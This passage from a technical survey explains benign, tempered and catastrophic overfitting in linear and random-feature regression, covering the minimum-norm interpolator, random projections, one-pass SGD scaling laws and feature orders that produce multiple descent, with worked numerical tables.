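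The large model can also have some predictive power in this design. In some runs, the 20 true coefficients are all between 1 and 2. Because they have the same sign, about 83% of the signal variance lies along the strong direction. With an SNR of 5 and clean training data, the formula gives a test error of about 104 at p = 5,000, compared with 92 at p = 20 and 326 for predicting zero. The fit at p = 5,000 recovers nearly all of the signal in the strong direction and almost none of the remaining 17%.

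## Benign overfitting: when fitting the noise costs almost nothing

A model that fits noisy training data exactly also fits the noise, which always adds to its test error. In some problems, both this added error and the rest of the excess error go to zero as n grows. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler named this benign overfitting and found which feature covariances allow it. Their result explains how much the weak directions can reduce the error from fitting noise.

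### The theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study the minimum-norm interpolator for features that are linear transformations of independent variables without heavy tails. They split the directions into strong and weak ones at

k* = the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn,

where r_k is the effective rank after removing the k strongest directions. The constant b is larger than one and depends only on the tails of the feature distribution. Beyond k*, the total remaining variance is at least bn times the largest remaining variance, so no single weak direction stands out.

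If k* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the noise adds, up to constant factors,

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Bartlett and colleagues prove this as an upper bound that holds with high probability and as a lower bound on the expected error, and the two match up to constants. In the earlier example, with 10 directions of variance 1, 1,000 of variance 0.001 and 100 data points, r_9 is 2 and r_10 is 1,000, so k* is 10 for any b up to 10. The expression gives (0.1 + 0.1)σ² = 0.2σ², against 0.22σ² from the κ formula. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it can't give this number by itself, but it holds at finite n for any set of eigenvalues, however large p is.

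The signal adds at most a constant times

‖β‖²λ_1 · max(√(r_0/n), r_0/n),

plus a term of order 1/√n. Bartlett and colleagues also give a partial converse. If r_0 exceeds a large enough multiple of n·ln(1 + r_0), then for some coefficient vector of any given length the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of ‖β‖²λ_1, with probability at least one quarter.

They therefore call a sequence of covariances, one for each n and scaled so that λ_1 = 1, benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero. Since R_k is at most p − k, the last condition forces p/n to infinity, so overfitting is never benign at a fixed ratio p/n, the setting of most exact double descent curves. The weak variances must also be nearly equal if p is only moderately larger than n, but they can be quite uneven if p is much larger.

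### Why the noise costs this much

Let z_i be the vector of the n training values of feature i, divided by its standard deviation. Then XXᵀ = Σ λ_i z_i z_iᵀ, and the noise adds

σ² Σ λ_i² z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i

to the error, with one term per direction.

Let T be the total variance of the weak directions, those beyond k*. When r_{k*} is at least bn, all n eigenvalues of the part of XXᵀ that comes from these directions are within a constant factor of T. In other words, as noted earlier, the data points are nearly perpendicular and equally long in the weak directions. The matrix (XXᵀ)⁻² is therefore at most of order 1/T², and each z_i has squared length of about n. Each weak direction then adds at most about λ_i²n/T² to the test error from fitting noise, and these bounds sum to n/R_{k*}.

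A strong direction needs more care, because it makes XXᵀ itself larger. Let M be XXᵀ without the contribution of direction i. A standard formula for the inverse of such a sum turns the term into

λ_i² z_iᵀM⁻²z_i / (1 + λ_i z_iᵀM⁻¹z_i)²,

which is less than z_iᵀM⁻²z_i/(z_iᵀM⁻¹z_i)². The variance λ_i has dropped out. The numerator is at most of order n/T². At most k* eigenvalues of M are much larger than T, so most of z_i lies where M is of order T, and z_iᵀM⁻¹z_i is at least of order n/T. The ratio is at most of order 1/n, the usual price of estimating one coefficient from n data points. The k* strong directions together cost k*/n.

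The bound on the bias has a shorter proof. The bias is βᵀΠΣΠβ, where Π projects onto the directions orthogonal to every training point. The sample covariance Σ̂ is zero in those directions, so Σ − Σ̂ can replace Σ. The bias is therefore at most ‖β‖² times the operator norm of Σ − Σ̂, which known results bound by a multiple of λ_1√(r_0/n) when r_0 is below n.

### A sharper account of the signal

This argument treats all directions alike, so its bound can be very loose. In the example, r_0 is 11 and √(11/100) is 0.33. If the signal lies in the strong directions, the bound on the bias is about a third of the null risk, before constants, while the κ formula gives 0.01%.

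Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, bound the bias, up to constants, by

Σ_{i>k} λ_iβ_i² + (T_k/n)² Σ_{i≤k} β_i²/λ_i,

where T_k is the total variance beyond direction k. The whole signal in the weak directions counts as lost. A strong direction loses only about the fraction T_k/(nλ_i) of its coefficient. In the example T_k/n is 0.01, so the bias is 0.0001 of the null risk, in agreement with the κ formula.

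They also prove a lower bound for coefficients with random signs. It has the same form as the missed signal in the κ formula, with T_k/n in place of κ. If k is the first split at which r_k exceeds n, the expressions in the two bounds differ by at most a factor of four.

Tsigler and Bartlett also drop the assumption that the features are built from independent variables. Their upper bounds require light tails in every direction and comparable eigenvalues in the weak part of XXᵀ. These conditions cover features that are uncorrelated but dependent, such as polynomial features.

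The two terms are small when, as in the spiked examples, the signal lies in the strong directions and those directions have variances far above T_k/n.

### A fixed infinite spectrum

Suppose now that the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances and that only n grows. Bartlett and colleagues take

λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1),

where β is here an exponent and not the coefficient vector. They prove that this spectrum is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1.

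If α is below one, or α is one and β at most one, the variances have an infinite sum, so r_0 is infinite. If α is above one, r_k is at most proportional to k, so it reaches bn only at a k* proportional to n, and the k*/n contribution to test error never vanishes. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) notes that, even for normal features, benign overfitting requires the variances to decay more slowly than every power law with exponent above one.

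In the narrow range between these cases, r_k is about k·ln(k)/(β − 1), which grows just enough faster than k for the excess error from noise to go to zero. It does so slowly, at a rate of about σ²(β − 1)/ln n. For β = 2, the κ formula still gives about 0.08σ² at a million data points.

### Power laws, and the three classes

The κ formula gives the exact limit for λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1. For large n an integral can replace the sum df1(κ) = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ), which must equal n:

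df1(κ) ≈ ∫ di/(1 + κi^α), which is a constant times κ^(−1/α).

Multiplying the derivative of this power by κ gives −df1/α. The same operation on each term λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of the sum gives −w_i(1 − w_i), where w_i is the share of coefficient i that the fit recovers, and these add up to −(df1 − df2). Hence

df1 − df2 = df1/α, so df2 = n(1 − 1/α),

and the noise cost σ²·df2/(n − df2) is σ²(α − 1).

The limit does not depend on n. As n grows, κ shrinks and the fit learns each fixed direction, so the bias goes to zero. But the number of directions with variance above κ grows in proportion to n, so the fraction of the data that goes to fitting noise stays the same. For α = 1.5, noise adds 0.5σ² to the test error. The earlier simulation with this spectrum, 150 data points and about 3,000 features gave 0.61σ², somewhat more because it cut off the weakest directions.

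*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) derived this result and built a classification around it. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the lowest possible value as n grows, tempered if it approaches a finite value above that, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. With a power-law spectrum and α > 1, overfitting is tempered and the test error approaches ασ². With a spectrum that decays at least as fast as i^(−ln i), it is catastrophic. In the paper's simulations with normal features and 1,024 data points, the test error was close to ασ² over a range of exponents.

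*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a test for any fixed infinite spectrum. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k goes to zero as k grows, tempered if it goes to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. For a power law, r_k is about k/(α − 1), so the ratio tends to α − 1, which equals the test error added by fitting the noise, in units of σ². If each variance is half the one before, r_k is 2 for every k, and the ratio goes to infinity.

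Mallinar and colleagues apply the classes to kernel regression, which is minimum-norm regression on an infinite set of features defined by a similarity function (the kernel). For inputs in d dimensions, the Laplace kernel's eigenvalues decay like i^(−(d+1)/d), so the predicted excess test error from fitting the noise is σ²/d. This overfitting is tempered, and it is milder in higher dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues decay much faster, and its overfitting is catastrophic.

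The predicted class is more reliable here than the predicted error, because kernel features are far from independent. In one dimension, the Laplace interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring data points as n grows. At a random position between two points, the line averages their noise with weights 1 − t and t, where t is uniform between 0 and 1. The resulting error is σ² times the mean of (1 − t)² + t², or 2σ²/3, while the formula gives σ².

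Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in image classifiers trained to fit partly mislabelled images exactly. More training data did not remove the test error, which settled at a level that rose with the share of wrong labels. Networks whose training they stopped early came close to the lowest possible error.

### Why a finite but large dimension helps

Benign overfitting requires the weak variances to decay slowly, so that many directions share the noise, but their sum must stay small compared with n, so that the fit does not lose the signal. These conditions conflict, and with infinitely many directions, only a very particular decay satisfies both. With finitely many, the sum is always finite, and the variances need not decay at all.

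Bartlett and colleagues show this with p directions, where the variance in direction k is an exponentially falling term, like e^(−k/τ), plus a small amount ε that is the same in every direction. With the exponential term alone, overfitting would be catastrophic. With the added variance, which totals T = εp, overfitting is benign exactly when, as n grows, p/n goes to infinity and both T/n and ln(n/T)/n go to zero. The last condition rules out a T that is exponentially small in n.

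The table applies the κ formula to one such case, with 100 data points, 10,000 directions and variances 2^(1−k) + T/p. The whole signal lies along the strongest direction.

| Total added variance T | Directions with variance above T/n | Fitted noise | Bias, as a share of the null risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 74 | 2.4σ² | under 0.01% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 40 | 0.63σ² | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.07σ² | 0.01% |
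| 100 | 1 | 0.014σ² | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.010σ² | 97% |

If T is too small, the implicit ridge is so weak that the fit estimates dozens of irrelevant coefficients. Their number grows only with the logarithm of n/T, so T has to be extremely small before the noise adds much test error. If T is too large, fitting the noise adds almost no test error, but the fit loses the signal. The range between these extremes spans many orders of magnitude.

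Another example is a truncated power law, λ_k = k^(−α) for k up to p, with α between 0 and 1. Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign here when p grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)). For α = 1/2, the upper limit is n². As α goes to zero, the variances become equal and the range of allowed growth rates shrinks to nothing.

The stated condition for α = 1, that p must grow faster than e^(√n), is too strict. The proof omits a factor of k from R_k, which should be of order k·ln²(p/k). With that factor restored, it is enough that p/n goes to infinity while ln(p)/n goes to zero.

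### How many parameters an exact fit needs

The minimum-norm interpolator is only one of infinitely many exact fits, and a better choice might not need p to be far above n. To examine this, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, study the ideal interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest test error. Finding it requires knowing the true coefficients, so it can't be used in practice, but its test error is a lower bound for every exact fit.

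Its error is easy to work out for normal features. Any exact fit has the form β + δ with Xδ = ε, where ε is the vector of noise values. Rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated with variance one. The excess error is then ‖δ‖², and the ideal δ is the shortest vector that fits the noise. This is the isotropic problem with no signal, so the expected excess error is

σ²n/(p − n − 1),

whatever the covariance and the signal. No exact fit can do better on average. An excess error of 0.1σ² therefore needs at least 11n + 1 parameters, and 0.01σ² needs more than 100n.

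A linear predictor that fits much of the noise needs many extra parameters to keep its excess error low, even if the fit is not exact. Ghosh and Belkin (2022) prove in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss* that any linear predictor with low excess error either has a training error close to the noise level or has many more parameters than an exact fit requires. The result holds for every fitting method and every distribution of the data.

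A short argument gives a version for normal features. Suppose the model includes all relevant features and its average squared training error is fσ², with f below one. The vector Xδ must then remove part of the noise from the responses, so its length is at least about σ√n(1 − √f). For features of variance one, X stretches a vector by at most about √n + √p. Hence

excess error ≥ σ²(1 − √f)²/(1 + √(p/n))².

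By this bound, an excess error of 0.01σ² requires p to be at least 81n if the model fits the training data exactly (f = 0), and at least 3.7n if the fit leaves half of the noise variance in the training errors (f = 1/2).

These bounds support half of the common claim about double descent. A model that fits noisy data exactly needs a high ambient dimension to have a small excess error, but a high ambient dimension is not sufficient. An infinite power-law spectrum has unlimited ambient dimension, and the minimum-norm interpolator still has an excess error of σ²(α − 1).

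### Other ways to choose the exact fit

Exact fitting does not always require a low effective dimension, though the minimum-norm rule does. With isotropic features and p far above n, the minimum-norm interpolator loses almost all of the signal. For signals with few non-zero coefficients, Muthukumar and colleagues construct a two-step interpolator that first recovers the signal with a method suited to sparse coefficients, then spreads the remaining noise over all features. Its error has the best possible order among all interpolators.

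Changing the norm can have a similar effect. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* studies the exact fits that minimize the sum of |b_j|^q, where q = 2 is the usual rule and q = 1 favours sparse coefficients. It summarizes earlier work on isotropic normal features with a single non-zero coefficient and p = n². In that setting, fitting the noise with q = 1 adds the logarithmic error of sparse interpolators, here of order σ²/ln n, but a q slightly above one brings the error close to σ²/n, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 data points, and ignoring constants and those factors, the errors are 0.14σ² and 0.001σ². The 2026 paper gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting for every q above one, without requiring normal or isotropic features.

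Exact fits with low test error can be rare. For linear classification, Chen and El Alaoui (*How abundant are good interpolators?*, 2026) prove that almost all classifiers that fit the training data have nearly the same test error when p is far enough above n. In their numerical comparison, gradient descent finds one with lower test error than the vast majority.

### Small changes to the covariance

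Seemingly negligible details of the covariance can determine whether overfitting is benign. In the earlier example with n² directions of variance 1/n², raising n of them to variance 1/n increased the test error added by fitting the noise from nearly zero to 0.17σ². Imanov and colleagues add one direction of variance 1 to both covariances, which hardly changes this added error in either case. The largest eigenvalue of the difference between the two matrices is now less than 1/n of the largest eigenvalue of either. By the usual measures of distance, the matrices become identical as n grows, yet overfitting is benign for one and tempered for the other.

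Imanov and colleagues find a distance that does limit the change in df2. It is the sum of the absolute changes in ln λ_i over all directions, after allowing for a common rescaling, and they prove that df2 changes by at most 8/27 of this sum. Benign overfitting therefore survives any change whose sum is small compared with n. In the example the sum is n·ln n, because n directions each change by a factor of n. If every eigenvalue changes by at most 10%, df2 changes by at most a factor of 1.1⁴, or 1.46, so errors of this kind in an estimated covariance are harmless. These theorems are exact for the κ formula, but they apply to the actual error only where the formula is accurate.

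The same sensitivity appears in features of handwritten digits. Multiplying the variance of the five strongest directions by 1,000 left the fitted noise at about 1.3σ². Multiplying the variance of 300 directions below κ by 1,000 raised it to 2.7σ², although the covariance changed by only 28% of its largest eigenvalue.

### More data is not the same as more parameters

Benign overfitting concerns what happens as n grows, with a covariance given for each n. Double descent curves hold n fixed and increase p. Even in a benign sequence of problems, test error can rise as p increases at fixed n.

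The truncated power law with α = 1/2 shows the difference. Overfitting is benign if p grows like n^1.5, since this lies between n and n². The table gives the values of the κ formula for a signal of variance 1 along the strongest direction, with σ² = 0.1. For comparison, always predicting zero has an excess error of 1.

| n | p | Bias | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
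| 100 | 350 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.91 | under 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The excess error falls from 0.15 with 100 data points and 1,000 features to 0.03 with 10,000 data points and a million features, as expected from the theorem. With a million features but still only 100 data points, it rises to 0.91. At n = 100, the error falls from its peak until about p = 350 and then rises, because each further feature adds to the total weak variance and so strengthens the implicit ridge.

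In the isotropic model with an SNR of at most one, test error falls steadily as p grows, but overfitting is never benign.

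## Random projections of a problem with a power-law spectrum

With random projections, the order of the features no longer matters, because each of the model's p features is a random mixture of all the original ones. Beyond p = n, the test error falls with every added parameter, whatever the eigenvalues of the feature covariance. The eigenvalues, the target and the noise determine how low the error gets and whether a smaller model would predict better.

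### The construction

Suppose the response is xᵀβ plus noise of variance σ², where x contains the d original features and d may be very large. Let S be a random matrix with d rows and p columns whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The model uses the p mixtures Sᵀx as its features and fits a coefficient vector η to them by least squares, choosing the exact fit with the smallest norm if p > n. Its prediction is xᵀSη, so its coefficient vector on the original features is Sη, a combination of the p columns of S. An extra column lets the model represent more coefficient vectors but changes neither β nor the lowest achievable test error, σ².

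Bach works out the error as n, p and d grow in proportion. For each p, let κ_p be the number that solves

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ_p) = p.

At p = n this is the implicit ridge κ. The p mixtures can capture a share λ_i/(λ_i + κ_p) of the signal variance in direction i, and these shares add up to p. Even the best predictor on the mixtures therefore misses

s_p = Σ λ_iβ_i² · κ_p/(λ_i + κ_p).

Let B and V be the bias and variance of the minimum-norm interpolator on all d original features. Bach's formulas, with both errors measured from σ², are then:

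| | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| p < n | s_p/(1 − p/n) | σ²p/(n − p) |
| p > n | B + s_n · n/(p − n) | V + σ²n/(p − n) |

Below p = n, the two terms and σ² add up to a test error of (σ² + s_p)/(1 − p/n). The missed signal s_p acts as extra noise, and the fit inflates both it and σ² by 1/(1 − p/n). Adding mixtures lowers s_p but raises the inflation, so the error can fall first and then rise towards the peak. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, s_p falls too slowly to offset the inflation if d > n, so the bias rises from the start.

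When p > n, the test error is that of the full problem plus (σ² + s_n) · n/(p − n), which shrinks as p grows. Bach's curve therefore shows double descent for a single prediction problem, provided the eigenvalues decay fast enough to produce the first descent.

Bach's example has 200 data points and 400 original features, the kth with variance proportional to 1/k. The signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, so predicting zero gives a test error of 1.25. By the formulas, the lowest error with fewer random projections than data points is 0.99, near p = 40 projections. The error is 1.21 at p = 400 and 0.92 at p = 800, and it approaches 0.77 as p grows. The model needs about 600 projections, three times the number of data points, to beat the best small model.

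### Why the fall never reverses

For normally distributed S, the second descent follows from an argument that holds for every training set. Let β̂ be the minimum-norm interpolator on the original features. The model with p mixtures also fits the training data exactly, so its coefficient vector Sη equals β̂ plus a vector v that is perpendicular to every training point.

The part of S perpendicular to the training points is independent of the features that the model trains on, so v is random, with mean zero and the same variance in every unseen direction. That variance is ‖η‖², which averages ‖β̂‖²/(p − n − 1) over draws of S. The random mixtures therefore add

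‖β̂‖² · (total variance of the data in unseen directions)/(p − n − 1)

to the test error of β̂. Only the denominator depends on p. On average, ‖β̂‖² is about (σ² + s_n)/κ and the unseen variance is about nκ, and their product gives Bach's extra term.

This also explains why the curve ends at the error of the full problem. Infinitely many random mixtures give exactly the same predictions as β̂, and Bach points out that one can compute β̂ instead. Using a finite number adds random error.

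This error can be large even when the mixtures contain all the information in the original features. In the earlier example with 40 data points, 100 uncorrelated features and σ² = 0.04, the model with all 100 features has a test error of 0.67. Bach's formula gives a test error of 1.09 for 100 random mixtures of these features, which is worse than predicting zero. The random weights stretch some directions and shrink others, and the minimum-norm interpolator relies on the stretched ones.

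### Power laws for the eigenvalues and the target

Theorists often assume that the variances and the signal both follow power laws:

λ_i = i^(−a) and λ_iβ_i² = i^(−b), with a and b above one.

A larger a concentrates the data in fewer directions. A larger b concentrates the signal in the strong directions, which makes the problem easier. If b = a, all the coefficients β_i have the same size. Data with this spectrum have an unlimited ambient dimension but a low effective rank, with r_0 = 1.6 for a = 2.

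For b below a + 1, the missed signal s_p falls like p^(−(b−1)). For large n, the error of the full problem is approximately aσ² plus a term that falls like n^(−(b−1)). The aσ² consists of the floor σ² and the σ²(a − 1) that noise adds when the model fits the training data exactly under a power-law spectrum.

When a = b = 2, the sum that defines κ_p is close to π/(2√κ_p) − 1/2, so κ_p is about π²/(2p + 1)². The missed signal s_p is pκ_p, or roughly 2.5/p. The table gives the resulting test errors for 100 data points, a signal variance of 1.64 and two noise levels.

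| p | Test error, σ² = 0.01 | Test error, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.64 |
| 12 | 0.23 | 1.35 |
| 45 | 0.116 | 1.92 |
| 90 | 0.37 | 10.3 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 4.06 |
| 200 | 0.079 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 2.02 |
| Limit | 0.044 | 2.01 |

The errors in both columns fall steadily beyond p = n and then level off. With little noise, the limit is less than half the error of the best small model, but with σ² = 1 it is well above the error of 1.35 that 12 mixtures achieve.

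For large n, the infinite model beats every model below the threshold if the noise variance σ² is less than about 16/n, or about 6.5 times the signal that the infinite model misses. This limit is 0.16 with 100 data points, about a tenth of the signal variance, and 0.0016 with 10,000. If σ² stays fixed as data accumulate, the best model below the threshold eventually has lower error, because its error approaches σ² while the infinite model's approaches 2σ².

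The error levels off at the same rate whatever the spectrum. The random mixtures add σ² + s_n to the error at p = 2n, a tenth of that at p = 11n, and a hundredth at p = 101n.

### More random features with a tuned ridge penalty

A random projection is the linear case of a random feature, which is any function of the input with randomly drawn weights, such as φ(wᵀx). *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) studies ridge regression on such features. It shows that with the best ridge penalty for each model size, adding random features or data never raises the test error. Adding either lowers the error as long as the target has some component that the features can learn.

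The result holds for any eigenvalues, target and noise level, but the features must be independent draws from one distribution, so it does not cover features added in a chosen order. Simon and colleagues prove it for a formula that estimates the test error, not for the error itself. They derive the formula non-rigorously, by replacing the eigenfunctions of the features with normal variables. The formula closely matches their experiments with 256 data points, on both synthetic data and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

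Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) later proved the formula in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. For typical spectra, its relative error is of order 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a positive ridge penalty, though the penalty may shrink like a power of n. It also requires certain sums over the eigenfunctions to stay close to their averages, a condition they acknowledge fails for many nonlinear features. They expect the formula to hold more widely, and their tests on real data support this.

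Simon and colleagues explain the benefit of extra features through the shares λ_i/(λ_i + κ_p). Without a ridge penalty, the shares add up to the smaller of n and p. Past p = n, the total stays at n, and extra features make the model a less noisy approximation of the one with infinitely many features.

In the example with a = b = 2, n = 100 and σ² = 1, the best ridge penalty lowers the infinite model's error from 2.01 to 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the best small model without a penalty. With σ² = 0.01, the best penalty lowers the infinite model's error only from 0.044 to 0.042.

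Under some conditions the best penalty is zero even though the data are noisy. For power-law problems with infinitely many features, Simon and colleagues find that exact fitting is optimal for large n if and only if

noise variance ≤ (b − a)/(a(a − 1)) × (test error without noise or ridge penalty).

With a = 2 and b = 3, the noise variance can be up to half of the noiseless error. With b = a, any noise makes the best penalty positive. Because the noiseless error shrinks as n grows, a fixed noise variance eventually becomes too large to meet the condition. In experiments on three image collections with a convolutional kernel, test error was lowest when training error was nearly zero. Adding noise to the labels made the best penalty positive.

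### One pass over the data

Exact fitting is only one way to train the p coefficients. Stochastic gradient descent updates them after each data point, using only the error on that point, and in a single pass it uses every point once. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, analyse this method on random projections of infinitely many normal features with λ_i = i^(−a). The true coefficients are random and of equal expected size (b = a), and the noise variance is one. They prove that the test error exceeds σ² by an amount of order

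p^(−(a−1)) + n^(−(a−1)/a),

where logarithmic factors multiply the second term. The first term comes from signal that the mixtures miss, and the second from limited data. There is no peak at p = n. In simulations with a = 2, the fitted exponents were 1.07 for parameters and 0.49 for data, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5.

For a = 2 and a million data points, the error above σ² is 1/p + 1/√n, ignoring constants, and the second term is 0.001. The theorem uses n/log₂ n instead of n, which lowers the effective number of data points to about 50,000 and raises that term to 0.0045.

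| p | 1/p | Sum, without the logarithm | Sum, with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0145 |
| 224 | 0.0045 | 0.0055 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0055 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0045 |

The two terms are equal at p = 1,000 without the logarithm and at p = 224 with it. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so these values are only orders of magnitude. Adding parameters stops helping much while p is still a tiny fraction of n. Going from 10,000 parameters to a million lowers the error by about a tenth at most, while quadrupling the data would roughly halve it.

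If the compute required is proportional to p times n, the best way to use a compute budget C is to grow p like C^(1/(a + 1)) and n like C^(a/(a + 1)), so that n grows like p^a. For a = 2, n grows like p², although Lin and colleagues describe the data size as only "slightly larger" than the model size.

### Why the variance term drops out

Textbook theory predicts a variance that grows with the number of parameters, yet the law above contains no such term. The reason is that a single pass fits only the strongest directions. Each step of size t shrinks the expected error in direction i by a factor of 1 − tλ_i, so after n steps the fit has learned the directions with λ_i above about 1/(nt). For a = 2 and t = 1, these are the first 1,000 directions out of infinitely many. The variance is therefore of order

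min(p, (nt)^(1/a))/n.

It grows with p only until p reaches the number of directions that one pass can learn. With a million data points, it stops growing at 0.001.

When t is of constant order and p is above n^(1/a), the formulas of Lin and colleagues give a variance of order n^(−(a−1)/a), the same as the data term. Their claim that the variance is strictly smaller in order than the other errors is therefore not quite right. The law has no separate variance term because the data term absorbs it. The ratio of the variance to the bias is about t, so the variance becomes negligible only for small step sizes.

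On the same problem, the minimum-norm interpolator fits far more noise. Its implicit ridge is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² instead of roughly 10⁻⁶, and its error stays at least 1 above σ² however many mixtures it uses. By Bach's formula, ordinary least squares on about 1,600 mixtures gets within 0.003 of σ², but adding more would raise its error, which would peak at a million mixtures.

For easier targets, with b between a and a + 1, the variance can dominate even after one pass. Take a = 2, b = 2.5, a million data points and a step size of one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error above σ² roughly doubles from 0.0005 at p = 250 to 0.001 at p = 1,000. Reducing the step size to about 0.06 removes this rise, as tuning a ridge penalty would.

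### Training for longer

The number of training steps also affects how many parameters are useful. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) studies stochastic gradient descent that draws the same data points repeatedly. For hard targets, with b < a, reused data work as well as fresh data up to about n^(a/b) steps. With a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million data points, that is 100 million steps, or about 100 passes. Going from one pass to 100 lowers the data term from 0.032 to 0.01 and raises the number of useful parameters from about 1,000 to 10,000, up to constants and logarithms.

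Beyond that point variance dominates the test error, because it grows with the number of steps until the fit has learned p directions. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, describe the same pattern for power-law features without a projection. Their theory tracks each direction separately during training, and the coefficients of the strong directions approach their true values first. The test error falls to a minimum and then rises, so stopping early acts as a penalty.

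### Nonlinear random features

These laws assume that the model's own features have a power-law spectrum. If the original data have one, a random linear projection preserves it. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that adding a nonlinear step also preserves the power law, with the same exponent apart from a logarithmic correction. They take normal data with λ_i of order i^(−a), apply a random projection and then apply a polynomial of degree k to each output. The j-th eigenvalue of the result is of order (log^(k−1)(j + 1)/j)^a for nearly all of the p eigenvalues.

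The nonlinear step also raises the ambient dimension. Linear mixtures of v original features vary in at most v directions, but a polynomial of degree k can spread the power law over roughly v^k directions. The model can therefore have many more useful random features than the data have original features.

The spectrum of the data still affects how much a nonlinear model can learn. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies kernel regression on normal data whose variances decay with an exponent between 0 and 1. For isotropic data in d dimensions, learning the degree-m polynomial part of a target takes on the order of d^m data points. For power-law data, they find that this number depends on the effective dimension, not d. With 10,000 features and an exponent of 1/2, the effective rank r_0 is about 200, although R_0 is about 4,000. In this setting,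 a low effective dimension does make prediction easier, as the common explanation of double descent suggests.

A large random-feature model can also learn well from poor labels. In Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, a student model learns only from a teacher model's predictions. With a suitable ridge penalty and enough features, the student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data grow, even when the teacher's error does not fall at all. If the teacher already has the best penalty, the student cannot improve the rate. Earlier work on regression without a penalty also found no improvement in the rate, so extra parameters alone do not explain the student's faster rate.

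### What carries over to neural networks

To the extent that the assumptions about the features hold, the results above also apply to the linearised networks described earlier, in which the first layer stays random or all the weights barely move. Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a first step towards explaining why wider networks usually predict better when properly tuned, but they prove it only for networks in which only the last layer is trained.

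Ordinary training also changes the earlier layers, which makes the features depend on the target. Bach's argument doesn't apply in that case, because it requires mixtures drawn independently of the data. Defilippis and colleagues cite proofs that trained networks can outperform linearised ones on some problems, so the linear theory can underestimate what a network gains from its parameters.

Training also changes the spectrum. Paquette and colleagues measured a decay exponent of 1.35 for CIFAR-10 images and between 1.40 and 1.53 for the last layer of trained networks, depending on the architecture. If the rule σ²(a − 1) held for such features, fitting noise exactly would add 0.35σ² to the test error on the raw images and 0.53σ² on the layer with the steepest spectrum.

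Scaling laws for language models have the same form as the one-pass law, with one power of the number of parameters and one of the amount of data. Lin and colleagues (2024) conjecture that the variance is missing from these laws for the same reason, since developers train language models with one or a few passes over the data. They cite experiments in which the simple law broke down when training ran for up to seven passes.

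The exponents agree less well. The linear model always predicts a larger exponent for parameters than for data, because a is above one. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for language models, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, are consistent with this. A later re-analysis gave 0.35 and 0.37, a small difference in the opposite direction.

Dar and colleagues do not count language-model pretraining as a standard case of interpolation, so the one-pass law is the closer analogy. Under that law, adding parameters lowers test error without a second descent.

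## Feature orders that produce more than one peak

With random projections, test error keeps falling as p grows beyond n because every added feature comes from the same distribution. If later features differ from earlier ones, the error can rise again beyond p = n, and can do so more than once.

### Choosing where the error rises and falls

In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) add features one at a time, drawing each independently of the others from a distribution they choose. The response depends only on the features already in the model, so each number of features p gives a different regression problem, as in the isotropic model with all features included.

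Their proofs use the fact that the prediction at a new point x is a weighted sum of the training responses, hᵀy, so noise in the responses adds σ² times the average of ‖h‖² to the test error. The weights h best rebuild x from the training points, Xᵀh ≈ x, with one equation per feature.

When p < n, there are fewer equations than weights, so h solves them exactly and is the shortest solution. Each new feature adds an equation, which cannot make the shortest solution shorter. So when p < n, adding a feature never lowers the excess error, and Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable feature can raise it by any amount. This argument works only if the columns of X are linearly independent, which is true with probability one when the features have a joint density.

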